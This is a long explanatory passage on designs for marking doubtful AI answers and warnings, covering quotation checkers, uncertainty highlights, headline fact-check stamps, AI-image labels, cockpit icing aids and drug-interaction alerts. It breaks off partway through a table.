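Google seems to have dropped the feature during 2026. In November 2025, the index of Google's help pages still listed an article on how to "double-check responses". By May 2026, one English version of the index had dropped those words from the article's title, but the New Zealand version still had them. A video from the same month, *Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026), showed how to find the option in the menu under an answer. By October, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* described only a button that opens a panel of links. Google's *Release Notes* from September 2025 to July 2026 don't mention a withdrawal, so the removal is likely but not certain. If Google has removed the check, Gemini users must again open the links and judge the pages themselves.

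### Matching quotations to known documents

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a narrower checker they built for Story Assistant, their chatbot for developing scripts about climate change. The chatbot drew on 162 research documents about climate storytelling that the University of Southern California had collected. The researchers instructed the language model to answer with word-for-word quotations and to decline questions that the documents did not cover. A separate program then looked for each quotation in the documents and underlined it in green, yellow or red, without the user having to request a check.

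The program ignores differences in punctuation and formatting. If it finds the quotation word for word, it gives a score of 1. If it finds only a passage with much of the same wording, allowing for paraphrases and omissions, it gives a score between 0.4 and 1. If it finds only three or more isolated keywords, it gives a score below 0.4. The underline is green for scores of 0.8 or more, yellow for scores from 0.4 to 0.8, and red for lower scores.

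Suppose a document contains the sentence "Viewers who saw the film were not more willing to fly less." A simple stand-in for the program's score on inexact matches is the number of words that the quotation and the sentence share in the same order, divided by the number of words in the longer of the two.

| Quotation in the chatbot's answer | Type of match | Score | Underline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Viewers who saw the film were not more willing to fly less." | Exact | 1 | Green |
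| "Viewers who saw the film were more willing to fly less." | Partial | 11/12, or 0.92 | Green |
| "Viewers of the film were no more willing to give up flying." | Partial | 7/12, or 0.58 | Yellow |
| "Most viewers said the film left them willing to pay a carbon tax." | Keywords | 5/13, or 0.38 | Red |

The second quotation drops the word "not" and reverses the finding, yet it gets a green underline. The third is a fair paraphrase and gets a yellow one. Xu and colleagues' formula may give somewhat different numbers, but any score based on shared wording has this weakness, because one word can change a sentence's meaning. A designer could reduce the problem by reserving green for exact matches, but the tool would then flag more harmless omissions.

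### How often the flags were right

In Xu and colleagues' user study, Story Assistant produced 1,340 quotations, and 84 of them (6.3%) had a yellow or red underline. The researchers read all 84 and found that 79 were wrong. The model had made up 37 quotations, attributed 36 to the wrong source and presented 6 paraphrases as quotations. The other five had been flagged by mistake.

So 94% of the matcher's flags were correct, compared with 47% for the imaginary checker in the first section, even though errors seem to have been rarer here. The matcher did better because correct quotations nearly always match their sources, so it flagged only roughly 0.4% of them, whereas the imaginary checker flagged 10% of the correct claims.

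The review covered only the flagged quotations, so nobody measured how many errors the program missed among the 1,256 with green underlines. If 2% of those were wrong, the program missed about 25 errors and caught about three-quarters of the total.

Here too, "wrong" means misquoted, because the program measured only agreement with the documents, whether or not they were true. One participant called answers about hydrogen "misleading and not factually correct", and another noticed outdated sources.

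### More hovering, but not clearly more checking

The study's 26 participants worked in film, journalism, games and other creative fields, and 17 had more than eight years' experience. Each spent 20 minutes developing climate stories with the coloured version and 20 minutes with a plain one. Both versions used the same model and attached numbered badges to quotations. Clicking a badge opened the source document. In the coloured version, people could also click the quotation itself to go straight to that passage.

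| Average per person | Plain version | Coloured version |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Source views under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.3 |
| Trust in the system (out of 7) | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Ease of verification (out of 7) | 5.2 | 5.4 |

The sixfold rise in hovering is less impressive than it looks, because quotations in the plain version did not respond to the mouse and only hovers over badges counted. In the coloured version, 525 of the 555 hovers were over underlined quotations. The other 30 were over badges, about 1.2 per person, compared with 3.5 in the plain version. People may have moved their attention from badges to quotations, and a mouse is also more likely to cross a long quotation by accident than a small badge.

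There is better evidence that the colours directed attention to low-scoring quotations, which were more likely to be wrong. Among the 18 people who hovered over both low-scoring and high-scoring quotations, each low-scoring one received 3.2 hovers on average, compared with 0.9 for each high-scoring one.

But opening a source takes more effort than hovering, and the increase in sources opened could easily be due to chance. The number of people who opened at least one rose from 11 to 17. There was a statistically significant increase in short views. This may be a good sign, because clicking a quotation led to the right passage, and a few seconds could be enough to check it. But the researchers made 16 comparisons between the two versions, and about one in 20 such comparisons would appear significant by chance, so this increase and the increase in trust should both be treated with caution.

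Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants detected errors, so it is unclear whether the added trust went mainly to the accurate quotations. One participant said that a confidence score of 100% increased their trust. That would be reasonable if they took the score to mean that the wording was accurate, but not if they took it to mean that the claim was true.

### Letting a program copy the text

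Story Assistant's model wrote out each quotation, and the program then checked it for mistakes. In a stricter design, the model only indicates where a quotation or figure should come from, and a program copies it from there.

In a method called symbolically grounded generation, the model receives a table in which every entry has a name. To state a car's cargo space, the model writes the entry's name where the number should be, and a program replaces the name with the number from the table. The interface can then link the number to its place in the table. Some citation features work similarly with documents. The software divides a document into numbered passages, the model gives a passage number with its claim, and the software copies out that passage for the reader.

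If the software works properly, the copied text is identical to the stored source, so the model cannot change a digit, drop a "not" or invent a quotation. The three false quotations in Steven Howe's appeal brief could not have come from a system that inserted all its quotations this way. The interface also records exactly which characters it copied, so it can mark them without estimating.

The model still chooses what to copy. If a table had one entry for seats up and another for seats folded, the shopping assistant could still make its mistake about the Toyota 4Runner by naming the wrong entry. Similarly, a legal assistant could copy the trial court's ruling from *Doo v. Packwood* and present it as the appeal court's.

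The model also writes the words around the copied text, so it can insert the correct unemployment rates for two years and then write that unemployment fell when it had risen. A total or percentage change may not be in the table, so either the program must calculate it or the model must supply it without the guarantee that copying provides. An interface that marks inserted text should mark only the copied figure or passage, because colouring the whole sentence would suggest that the program had checked the model's words too.

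### Explaining what might be wrong

Readers who see a yellow underline on a quotation know that something may be wrong with it and can compare it with the source. If an ordinary sentence contains several facts, colouring it gives them little idea what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding an explanation helps.

The system highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long AI answer, as well as relations between statements, such as two dates that conflict. A panel ranks these highlights by how much they need checking. Selecting one opens a card that describes the possible error and suggests how to check it. For a person's birthplace, the card might list a possible mix-up of locations and recommend a web search.

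U-Lens scores words, sentences and passages using signals that the model produces as it writes, such as token probabilities. Unlike the other systems in this section, it does not compare the answer with sources while someone is using it, so the reader has to do that. The researchers trained the scoring program on 7,059 examples that another AI model had labelled with the help of web searches.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each worked on two AI-written texts about a person, an event or a scientific topic. They had to imagine passing the text to a teammate and could check only five items, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another AI model. They used U-Lens for one text, and for the other they saw each sentence labelled as having low, medium or high support, based on the same scoring program.

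| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without errors (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |

All the differences except the one in correct judgements were statistically significant. The averages for checks are arithmetically possible only with 16 people, so the data for two participants were probably missing. If so, people wasted 2 of 80 checks with U-Lens and 28 of 80 with the labels.

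U-Lens was therefore very good at pointing people to errors, but they often failed to recognise them. About 97% of the items participants checked with U-Lens contained a mistake, so calling every item wrong would have beaten their 72.5% accuracy. With the labels, the same rule would have scored 65%, slightly more than participants' 62.5%. Some participants may have recorded an item as impossible to verify, which would be a sensible response to unclear evidence but would not count as a correct judgement.

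The results do not show how much the explanations contributed, because U-Lens also had finer highlights, a ranked list and suggested actions. Of the 18 participants, 16 said they used the list, scores and highlights to decide where to look first. A ranked list without explanations might have prevented most of the wasted checks.

The interviews do suggest some benefit from the explanations themselves. One participant saw from a card that a sentence about someone's legal career made several claims, including which city the person worked in and whether there was one law firm or more. Ten participants said the system helped them decide what to ask another model or look for on a web page, but eight said the cards contained too much information or repeated themselves.

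Mei and colleagues chose texts with a moderate number of errors, written by a small model, Qwen3-8B. A more accurate model would leave fewer errors to find, so more of the five checks would go to correct text. The study also did not count the errors left in the finished text, which matters because some participants admitted to neglecting unmarked passages.

### Verification buttons beside a false answer

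Even a good explanation helps only people who act on it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people put a question to an AI health assistant that gave false information, including a claim that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants who got a more conversational version of the assistant found it more credible.

The researchers also varied how people could verify the answer. Some could not check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that showed whether evidence backed the answer. Clicking it was optional for some and required for others before they could continue. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, trust fell only among people who clicked the button. The icon alone did not lower trust, as one would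 expect from the standing notices under chatbot answers.

Nearly half of the participants used the check when it was optional. That is far more than the 1% of visits on which people clicked a source in Google's AI summaries, but these participants believed they were helping to test a new product and had only one answer to consider. Those who chose to click may also have been more doubtful to begin with, as Knor and colleagues' results would suggest. Everyone in the required-button group had to click, so a lower rating in that group would be stronger evidence that the check itself made a difference.

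Every answer in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always an improvement. A real checker would make people doubt some good medical advice, as Google's did when it turned a true statement orange because its search had found nothing. Liao and Sundar's results do not show how many people would then reject the advice. A required check would also delay people on every correct answer, and after enough delays they might click through without reading the result.

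## FALSE stamps on news headlines and the meaning of a missing mark

Most of the checkers described so far leave some text unmarked, and readers have to guess what that means. Plain text in Google's chatbot, for example, could be a statement that there was too little information to evaluate, or one that was not meant as a fact. Some of the best evidence on how people interpret a missing mark comes from social media. In December 2016, Facebook began adding "Disputed" tags to stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Inventing a story takes much less work than debunking one, so many false stories were bound to go untagged.

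In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked whether tagging some false headlines makes people believe the untagged ones more. This possibility, which they named the *implied truth effect*, is a risk of *one-sided marking*, in which only doubtful items get a mark. *Two-sided marking* also marks items that have passed a check. The shopping experiment compared red figures alone with red and green ones, but it was too small to show which was better.

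### How a missing warning becomes evidence

Pennycook and colleagues derived the effect from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, so it does not depend on careless readers. The reader in their model starts with a belief about how likely a headline is to be true, and a rough idea of how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they make mistakes.

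Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines and expects half of them to be true. The reader also believes that fact-checkers have correctly judged 40 of the headlines, 20 true and 20 false.

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| No mark, when only false headlines get marks | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| No mark, when checked true headlines get marks too | 30 | 30 | 50% |

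One-sided marking removes 20 false headlines from the unmarked group and no true ones, so a headline without a warning is more likely to be true than before. Two-sided marking also removes 20 true headlines, which restores the balance. Mistakes by fact-checkers weaken the effect of one-sided marking but don't eliminate it. If the fact-checkers misjudged one headline in ten, 60% of the headlines without a warning would be true.

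This inference does no harm if the reader is right about how much the fact-checkers have covered. In the example, the reader's average belief in the false headlines falls from 50% to 37.5%, because belief in the 20 with warnings drops to zero. But marking only false headlines can backfire when readers overestimate how much has been checked. Suppose the fact-checkers had examined only four headlines, two of them false, while the reader still assumed 40. The other 48 false headlines would each seem 62.5% likely to be true, and average belief in the false headlines would rise to 60%.

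The balance in the last row of the table also assumes that fact-checkers are as likely to pick a true headline as a false one. If they focused on suspicious stories, the headlines they didn't check would be more trustworthy than average, even if they used both kinds of mark.

### "Disputed" tags and FALSE stamps

In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues had 5,271 Americans rate the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were false. One group saw no tags, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines.

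The group without tags rated false headlines 0.220 on average, on a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). In the other group, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged ones averaged 0.229. True headlines, which never had a tag, averaged 0.530 in the first group and 0.542 in the second. Overall, untagged headlines gained about a third as much credibility as tagged ones lost. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people did not notice the tag or did not know what it meant.

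In the second experiment, in February 2019, the researchers stamped the word "FALSE" in red across a headline's picture. The 1,568 participants were social media users willing to share political content. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. Before starting, they read what a missing stamp meant and that the fact-checking website Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, another saw FALSE on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw TRUE on 12 of the true ones.

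| Would consider sharing | No stamps | FALSE only | FALSE and TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The FALSE stamp nearly halved people's willingness to share the headlines that had it. But when only FALSE stamps were in use, people's willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points.

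The FALSE stamps still did more good than harm in this experiment, because they covered three-quarters of the false headlines. Across stamped and unstamped headlines combined, willingness to share false ones fell from 29.8% to 21.1%, while willingness to share true ones rose. But if the effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would make people more willing to share false headlines on average. Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third, though they note that, as their model would suggest, the effect may be weaker when people think most headlines are unchecked.

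According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Until the tag appeared, even a disputed story looked as though it might have passed a check.

### What the TRUE stamps changed

Once some headlines carried TRUE stamps, people were no more willing to share unstamped false headlines than when there were no stamps at all. Readers could now see how a headline that passed a check was marked, so they had less reason to think an unstamped one had passed.

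Participants' answers afterwards support this explanation. In the group with only FALSE stamps, 38.3% thought that unstamped headlines had been verified. The instructions had told them that such headlines could be either true or unchecked, but only 6.3% wrote that both were possible. In the group with both TRUE and FALSE stamps, 16.0% still thought unstamped headlines had been verified, despite the instructions.

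The model predicts that TRUE stamps will cancel the implied truth effect, but in the experiment they slightly reversed it. Willingness to share unstamped headlines was lower than when no headlines had stamps, by 2.9 points for false headlines and 5.7 for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they share. Perhaps some did not want friends to see them share an unstamped story when others had stamps.

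Using both TRUE and FALSE stamps makes people less willing to share true stories that nobody has checked. A TRUE stamp raised willingness to share by about five points, and a missing one lowered it by about six, so true stories gain on average only if more than about half of them get the stamp. In this experiment, three-quarters did. Compared with FALSE stamps alone, using both stamps lowered average willingness to share false headlines from 21.1% to 17.0%, and true headlines from 44.5% to 43.3%. The drop for false headlines is worth the smaller drop for true ones, although the stamps in the experiment were always right and the sharing was hypothetical.

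### An earlier test that found no clear effect

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of Facebook-style tags on 2,994 people in May 2017, two months before the first of those experiments. Most participants saw nine headlines, six of them false. In some groups, four of the false headlines were tagged either "Disputed" or "Rated false". People accepted false headlines as accurate 29% of the time without tags, 19% when the headlines were tagged "Disputed", and 16% when they were tagged "Rated false".

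The tags had no statistically significant effect on belief in untagged headlines, but this is weak evidence against the implied truth effect. Belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale with "Disputed" tags and by 0.04 with "Rated false" tags, compared with about 0.03 on the same scale in Pennycook's first experiment. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not precise enough to detect an effect that small.

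There is more evidence that warnings work on the headlines that carry them. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) describes experiments on several survey platforms in which fact-checkers' warnings generally reduced both belief in false headlines and sharing of them.

### Labels that report origin

More recent tests of spillover to unlabelled items have used AI-generated images, which the European Union and China now require companies to label. An "AI-generated" label shows where an image came from but not whether the accompanying claim is accurate, since both AI images and real photographs can illustrate true or false stories.

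In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts and asked whether the events in the pictures had happened. Six posts had real news photographs and six had images made or altered with AI. Three of the AI images carried the label "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for another, while a third group saw no labels.

Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in unlabelled images rose by about 0.02. For unlabelled real photographs, the rise was 0.024, which was statistically significant and made people's judgements more accurate. For unlabelled AI images, where more belief is harmful, the rise was 0.011 and could be due to chance. The study was too small to show whether the rise differed between the two kinds of image.

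The two labels had almost identical effects, although only "Misleading" warns of possible deception. People seem to have taken both as a general signal to be careful. Labels can affect text in the same way. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites several experiments in which people judged the same text less accurate when it had an AI label.

*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 Americans and Europeans saw 24 social media posts. Half of the AI images and half of the human-made images illustrated true claims, and the rest illustrated false ones. An AI label therefore gave no clue to whether a claim was true, but people treated it as one. Labels made them better at rejecting false claims with AI images (85% correct with a label, 82% without)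 but more likely to reject true claims with AI images. Labels also made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, which had no label. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The label might be a better clue on real social media, where AI images may accompany false claims more often. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. They also gave one group wrong labels on a third of the posts, and those participants still relied on the labels.

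How people interpret an origin label also depends on what else they think they are looking at. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Every sentence in a chatbot's answer comes from AI, so an origin label could not help readers decide which sentences to check.

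### A warning on every answer

A warning on every answer cannot create an implied truth effect, because no answer is left without one. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested such a warning on 419 Americans, each of whom read 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, and the researchers had prompted the model to add subtle fabrications to another six and blatant ones to the rest. In one set, the colour white became a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and neon green in the blatant one. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

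| | No warning | Warning on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating of genuine answers (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Accuracy rating of subtle fabrications (out of 5) | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Accuracy rating of blatant fabrications (out of 5) | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtle fabrications rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant fabrications rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more doubtful of fabricated answers without changing their ratings of genuine ones, which is better than we would expect from the flagging arithmetic. It probably worked by prompting people to use their own knowledge, much as the randomly placed "I'm not sure" did in the medical experiment.

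The benefit would probably be smaller in everyday use. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were fabricated, some absurdly, and participants did not have months to get used to the warning. Even with the warning, they failed to identify about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications, and they were no less willing to like or share fabricated answers.

A general warning can also make people doubt accurate information. In the study by Clayton and colleagues, some participants read a message about misleading articles before seeing any headlines. The message lowered their ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points out of 4 and of true ones by 0.12. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why only one of the warnings had this effect.

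### Three states in an AI answer

A program that checks an AI answer can find support for a claim, find evidence against it or reach no result. If the interface can show a claim in only two ways, one of them has to cover two of these outcomes. In the earlier example of a search-based checker, search results contradicted 8 of 100 claims, and 21 had no relevant results.

If the interface marks only the eight contradicted claims, the other 92 look alike and contain four errors. Three of those errors are among the 21 claims that the search could not settle. Giving these claims a third form would let a reader find those three errors by checking 21 claims instead of 92. In this example, 14% of the unsettled claims are wrong, compared with 10% of all claims. Readers should therefore trust them a little less than average, but are likely to trust them more if they don't have a third form.

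Readers also need to know which state is the default, meaning how a claim looks when the program hasn't marked it. The safest default is "not checked". Leaving supported claims plain would make the page look tidier, since they are usually the most common, but a claim would then also look supported if the checker crashed, skipped it or had not reached it yet. Chatbots display text as they write it, so every answer would look fully supported until the check finished, much as false stories on Facebook did before their tags appeared.

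A help-page note that plain text is unchecked would probably not be enough, because many participants in the headline experiment misread missing stamps even after reading the instructions. Unchecked claims could have their own mark, such as a dotted underline, with a short key beside the answer. A count such as "12 of 20 claims checked" would address the other cause of the implied truth effect, that readers overestimate how many claims were checked. None of these experiments tested either idea.

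The "supported" form needs the most restraint. A TRUE stamp in the headline experiment meant that human fact-checkers had verified the story, whereas a program's "supported" mark may mean only that it found a page with similar wording. Readers may well take the program's mark just as seriously. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), warnings on false information worked slightly better overall when people thought they came from AI than from fact-checkers, the platform or other users. A "source found" label would describe the check more accurately than a green tick.

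## Cockpit icing displays and ranked prescribing alerts

Pilots and hospital doctors judged computer-generated warnings long before chatbots existed. Researchers have used flight simulators to test whether people handle wrong advice better when a system reports its confidence in each message. Hospital records show how doctors respond to warnings that are usually unnecessary.

### Why wing ice and tail ice need opposite responses

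A wing stalls, or suddenly loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Ice makes this happen at a shallower angle. The pilot recovers by pushing the controls forward, which lowers the nose and reduces the angle.

The horizontal part of the tail works like an upside-down wing, pushing the back of the aircraft down to balance the main wing. According to Aviation Week's *Instruction Needed For Tail Plane Icing, Part 1*, it has to push harder when the pilot extends the flaps, the panels that give the wing more lift at low speed. If ice then makes the tail stall, the back of the aircraft rises and the nose drops. According to Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences*, the pilot has to pull back hard on the controls. A NASA video quoted in Aviation Week's *Instruction Needed For Tail Plane Icing, Part 2* also recommends returning the flaps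 to their previous setting.

A pilot who mistakes one kind of stall for the other will therefore make the stall worse. Very few aircraft are prone to tail stalls, but pilots of those aircraft may be unable to see the tail. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it.

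Bragg and colleagues were developing a system that would infer the effects of ice from changes in how the aircraft flew. Such a system has better evidence when turbulence or the pilot's movements disturb the aircraft than in calm, level flight. Its evidence is also weaker in some long waves of rising and sinking air, which reduce performance in much the same way as ice. A single figure for the system's reliability does not show these differences.

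### Naming the ice or giving an instruction

An icing aid can show pilots where the ice is (a *status display*) or recommend a response (a *command display*). Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Of the 27 pilots in the study, nine had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and four with no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

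With both displays, pilots did better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate and worse when it was inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues give stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls about 39% of the time, and it would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. These are rough estimates, since only nine pilots used each display.

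Wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display. A pilot who reads "tail ice" still has to work out the response, and may then notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving. A pilot told to pull back can skip that step. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues still see a use for commands when a pilot must react to a stall immediately, even if the response is sometimes wrong.

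Pilots seem to prefer the status approach for slower decisions too. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* describes two prototype AI tools for choosing an alternative airport during a flight. One unobtrusively pointed out data the pilot should know about, while the other suggested and ranked airports. In early feedback, pilots tended to favour the first. They also refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust a system, and wanted a guarantee that it was trustworthy. Designers cannot give that guarantee for an imperfect aid.

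### Confidence that changes with each approach

To adjust their trust sensibly, pilots need to know how confident an icing aid is in each diagnosis. Its average accuracy gives them no reason to doubt one diagnosis more than another. Suppose an aid makes 100 diagnoses, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 50% confidence. If both figures are accurate, it is right 45 + 25 = 70 times. A pilot who sees these figures can accept the 50 high-confidence diagnoses and look for other signs of ice in the remaining cases. If those signs give the right answer 70% of the time, the pilot will be right 45 + 35 = 80 times.

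McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this idea with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All had an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its continually updated confidence. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that examines the experiment, gives the overall reliability as 70% and says the updated display covered the current approach and the previous four.

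The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They more often followed advice they should have rejected, especially when they were busy.

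This is good evidence that a case-by-case display can work better than an average. The pilots were experienced, and a stall was a clear failure, even though more than one combination of controls could be safe. The result doesn't show that the aid was worth having, because the experiment had no group without one. In the earlier study, an aid with the same reliability seems to have caused more stalls than it prevented.

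The confidence figures were also better than most products could supply. McGuirl and Sarter, as quoted by Price, defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". Their results, like those for the red figures in the shopping experiment, show how people respond to a good signal, but not how often a real system would produce one.

The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display had not demanded extra attention. Price objects that a test everyone fails cannot show whether one group had less attention to spare.

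Price then tested confidence displays on the task of choosing a Medicare prescription drug plan with a computer's recommendation. One display was a face whose expression reflected the system's confidence. None of the displays affected people's trust or performance, even compared with no display.

The kind of task may be part of the explanation. Comparing many plans on many features takes up most of a person's attention, and Price argues that adding another number is unlikely to help. The pilots had no such list to compare. Price's participants also saw feedback after every decision, so they may have relied on how often the system had been right. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes a similar 2022 result, in which a model's confidence had limited effects on reliance when people also saw its measured accuracy.

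### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Prescribing software interrupts hospital doctors far more often than pilots encounter icing. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact harmfully with another one the patient takes, an alert describes the risk and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert (continue despite it).

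People develop *alert fatigue* when they see so many false alerts that they start dismissing all alerts. A doctor who finds nine of ten alerts irrelevant learns that dismissing an alert saves time and usually does no harm. If all ten look alike, the doctor comes to dismiss the relevant one too. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90%, which earlier research attributes to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

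Prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 drug interaction alerts that its software classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Half of those alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. The software searched for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period, so it may often have flagged patients who had stopped one drug before starting the other. It also ignored test results that would have shown that some patients were at low risk.

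Most of these overrides were defensible. Pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors had already dealt with the others, or the alerts were irrelevant to the patient.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them, most often saying that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did what they said, they followed the advice in about 60% of the overrides, though some may have picked the quickest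 reason to get past the screen.

Override rates are therefore a poor measure of whether alerts work, for the same reason that a single score is a poor measure of reliance on AI. If 100 out of 1,100 alerts matter, a doctor who acts on exactly those 100 has an override rate of 91%. A doctor who acts on 100 alerts at random has the same rate but catches only about nine of the ones that matter.

### Ranking alerts by severity

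If doctors dismiss serious alerts because they look like trivial ones, making the serious ones look different should help. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* by comparing records from hospital sites that ranked alerts by severity with records from sites that did not. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarises their findings from two hospitals' 2004 data, in which doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software ranked them and 34% where it did not.

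The difference is enormous, but ranking probably doesn't explain all of it. People almost never accept every warning they are free to dismiss, so the software with ranked alerts may have stopped doctors from completing the most dangerous orders, which would be error-proofing more than marking. The comparison was also retrospective, and the two hospitals may have differed in their patients, staff and habits as well as in their alerts.

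Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this result with a study of electronic prescribing in which an alert's severity had little effect on whether clinicians accepted it. Clinicians were especially likely to override an alert about a drug the patient had taken before. This is understandable, because the patient had apparently come to no harm. But a new drug or a change in kidney function could make the old combination dangerous.

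Hospitals also disagree on how to rank alerts. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on the number of levels. The US Veterans Administration used two, "critical" and "significant", while another scheme proposed five. Companies that supply interaction databases have to rate each pair of drugs for a generic patient, because they lack the clinical details needed to judge the benefits and risks for a particular person.

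*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends interrupting doctors for high-severity interactions and presenting the rest less intrusively. It also suggests considering details such as the patient's age, kidney function and other illnesses. The second recommendation matters as much as the first, because severity describes how much harm an interaction could do, not how likely it is to harm a particular patient. The teaching hospital's records show that doctors overrode nearly nine in ten alerts even for interactions its software had singled out as very severe.

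### Graded alarms

The pilots' confidence display showed likelihood, and an alarm can do so more simply. An ordinary alarm has one threshold and is either on or off. A *graded alarm* has two or more, so it can signal "possible" and "likely" separately.

The imaginary checker from the first section, which flags 80 wrong claims and 90 right ones, shows what grading can add. Suppose it has strong evidence against 60 of those 170 claims and weaker evidence against the other 110.

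| | Wrong claims | Right claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single flag | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| "Likely error" | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| "Possible error" | 30 | 80 | 27% |

A reader with time for 60 checks would find 50 errors by starting with the "likely" flags, but only about 28 by choosing among identical flags at random. The checker is no more accurate than before, but its flags now show information that it already had. Grading the flags should also slow alert fatigue, because people can learn to skip the "possible" ones while still paying attention to the "likely" ones.

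People respond to graded signals, though not very efficiently. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students looked for a target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present, using a yellow bar for 25%, an orange one for 50% and a red one for 75%. These figures were accurate, so three in four images with a red bar contained a target. After each image, students learned whether they had been right.

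The table gives the results for clear images. The last row follows from the other figures.

| Aid's stated confidence | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
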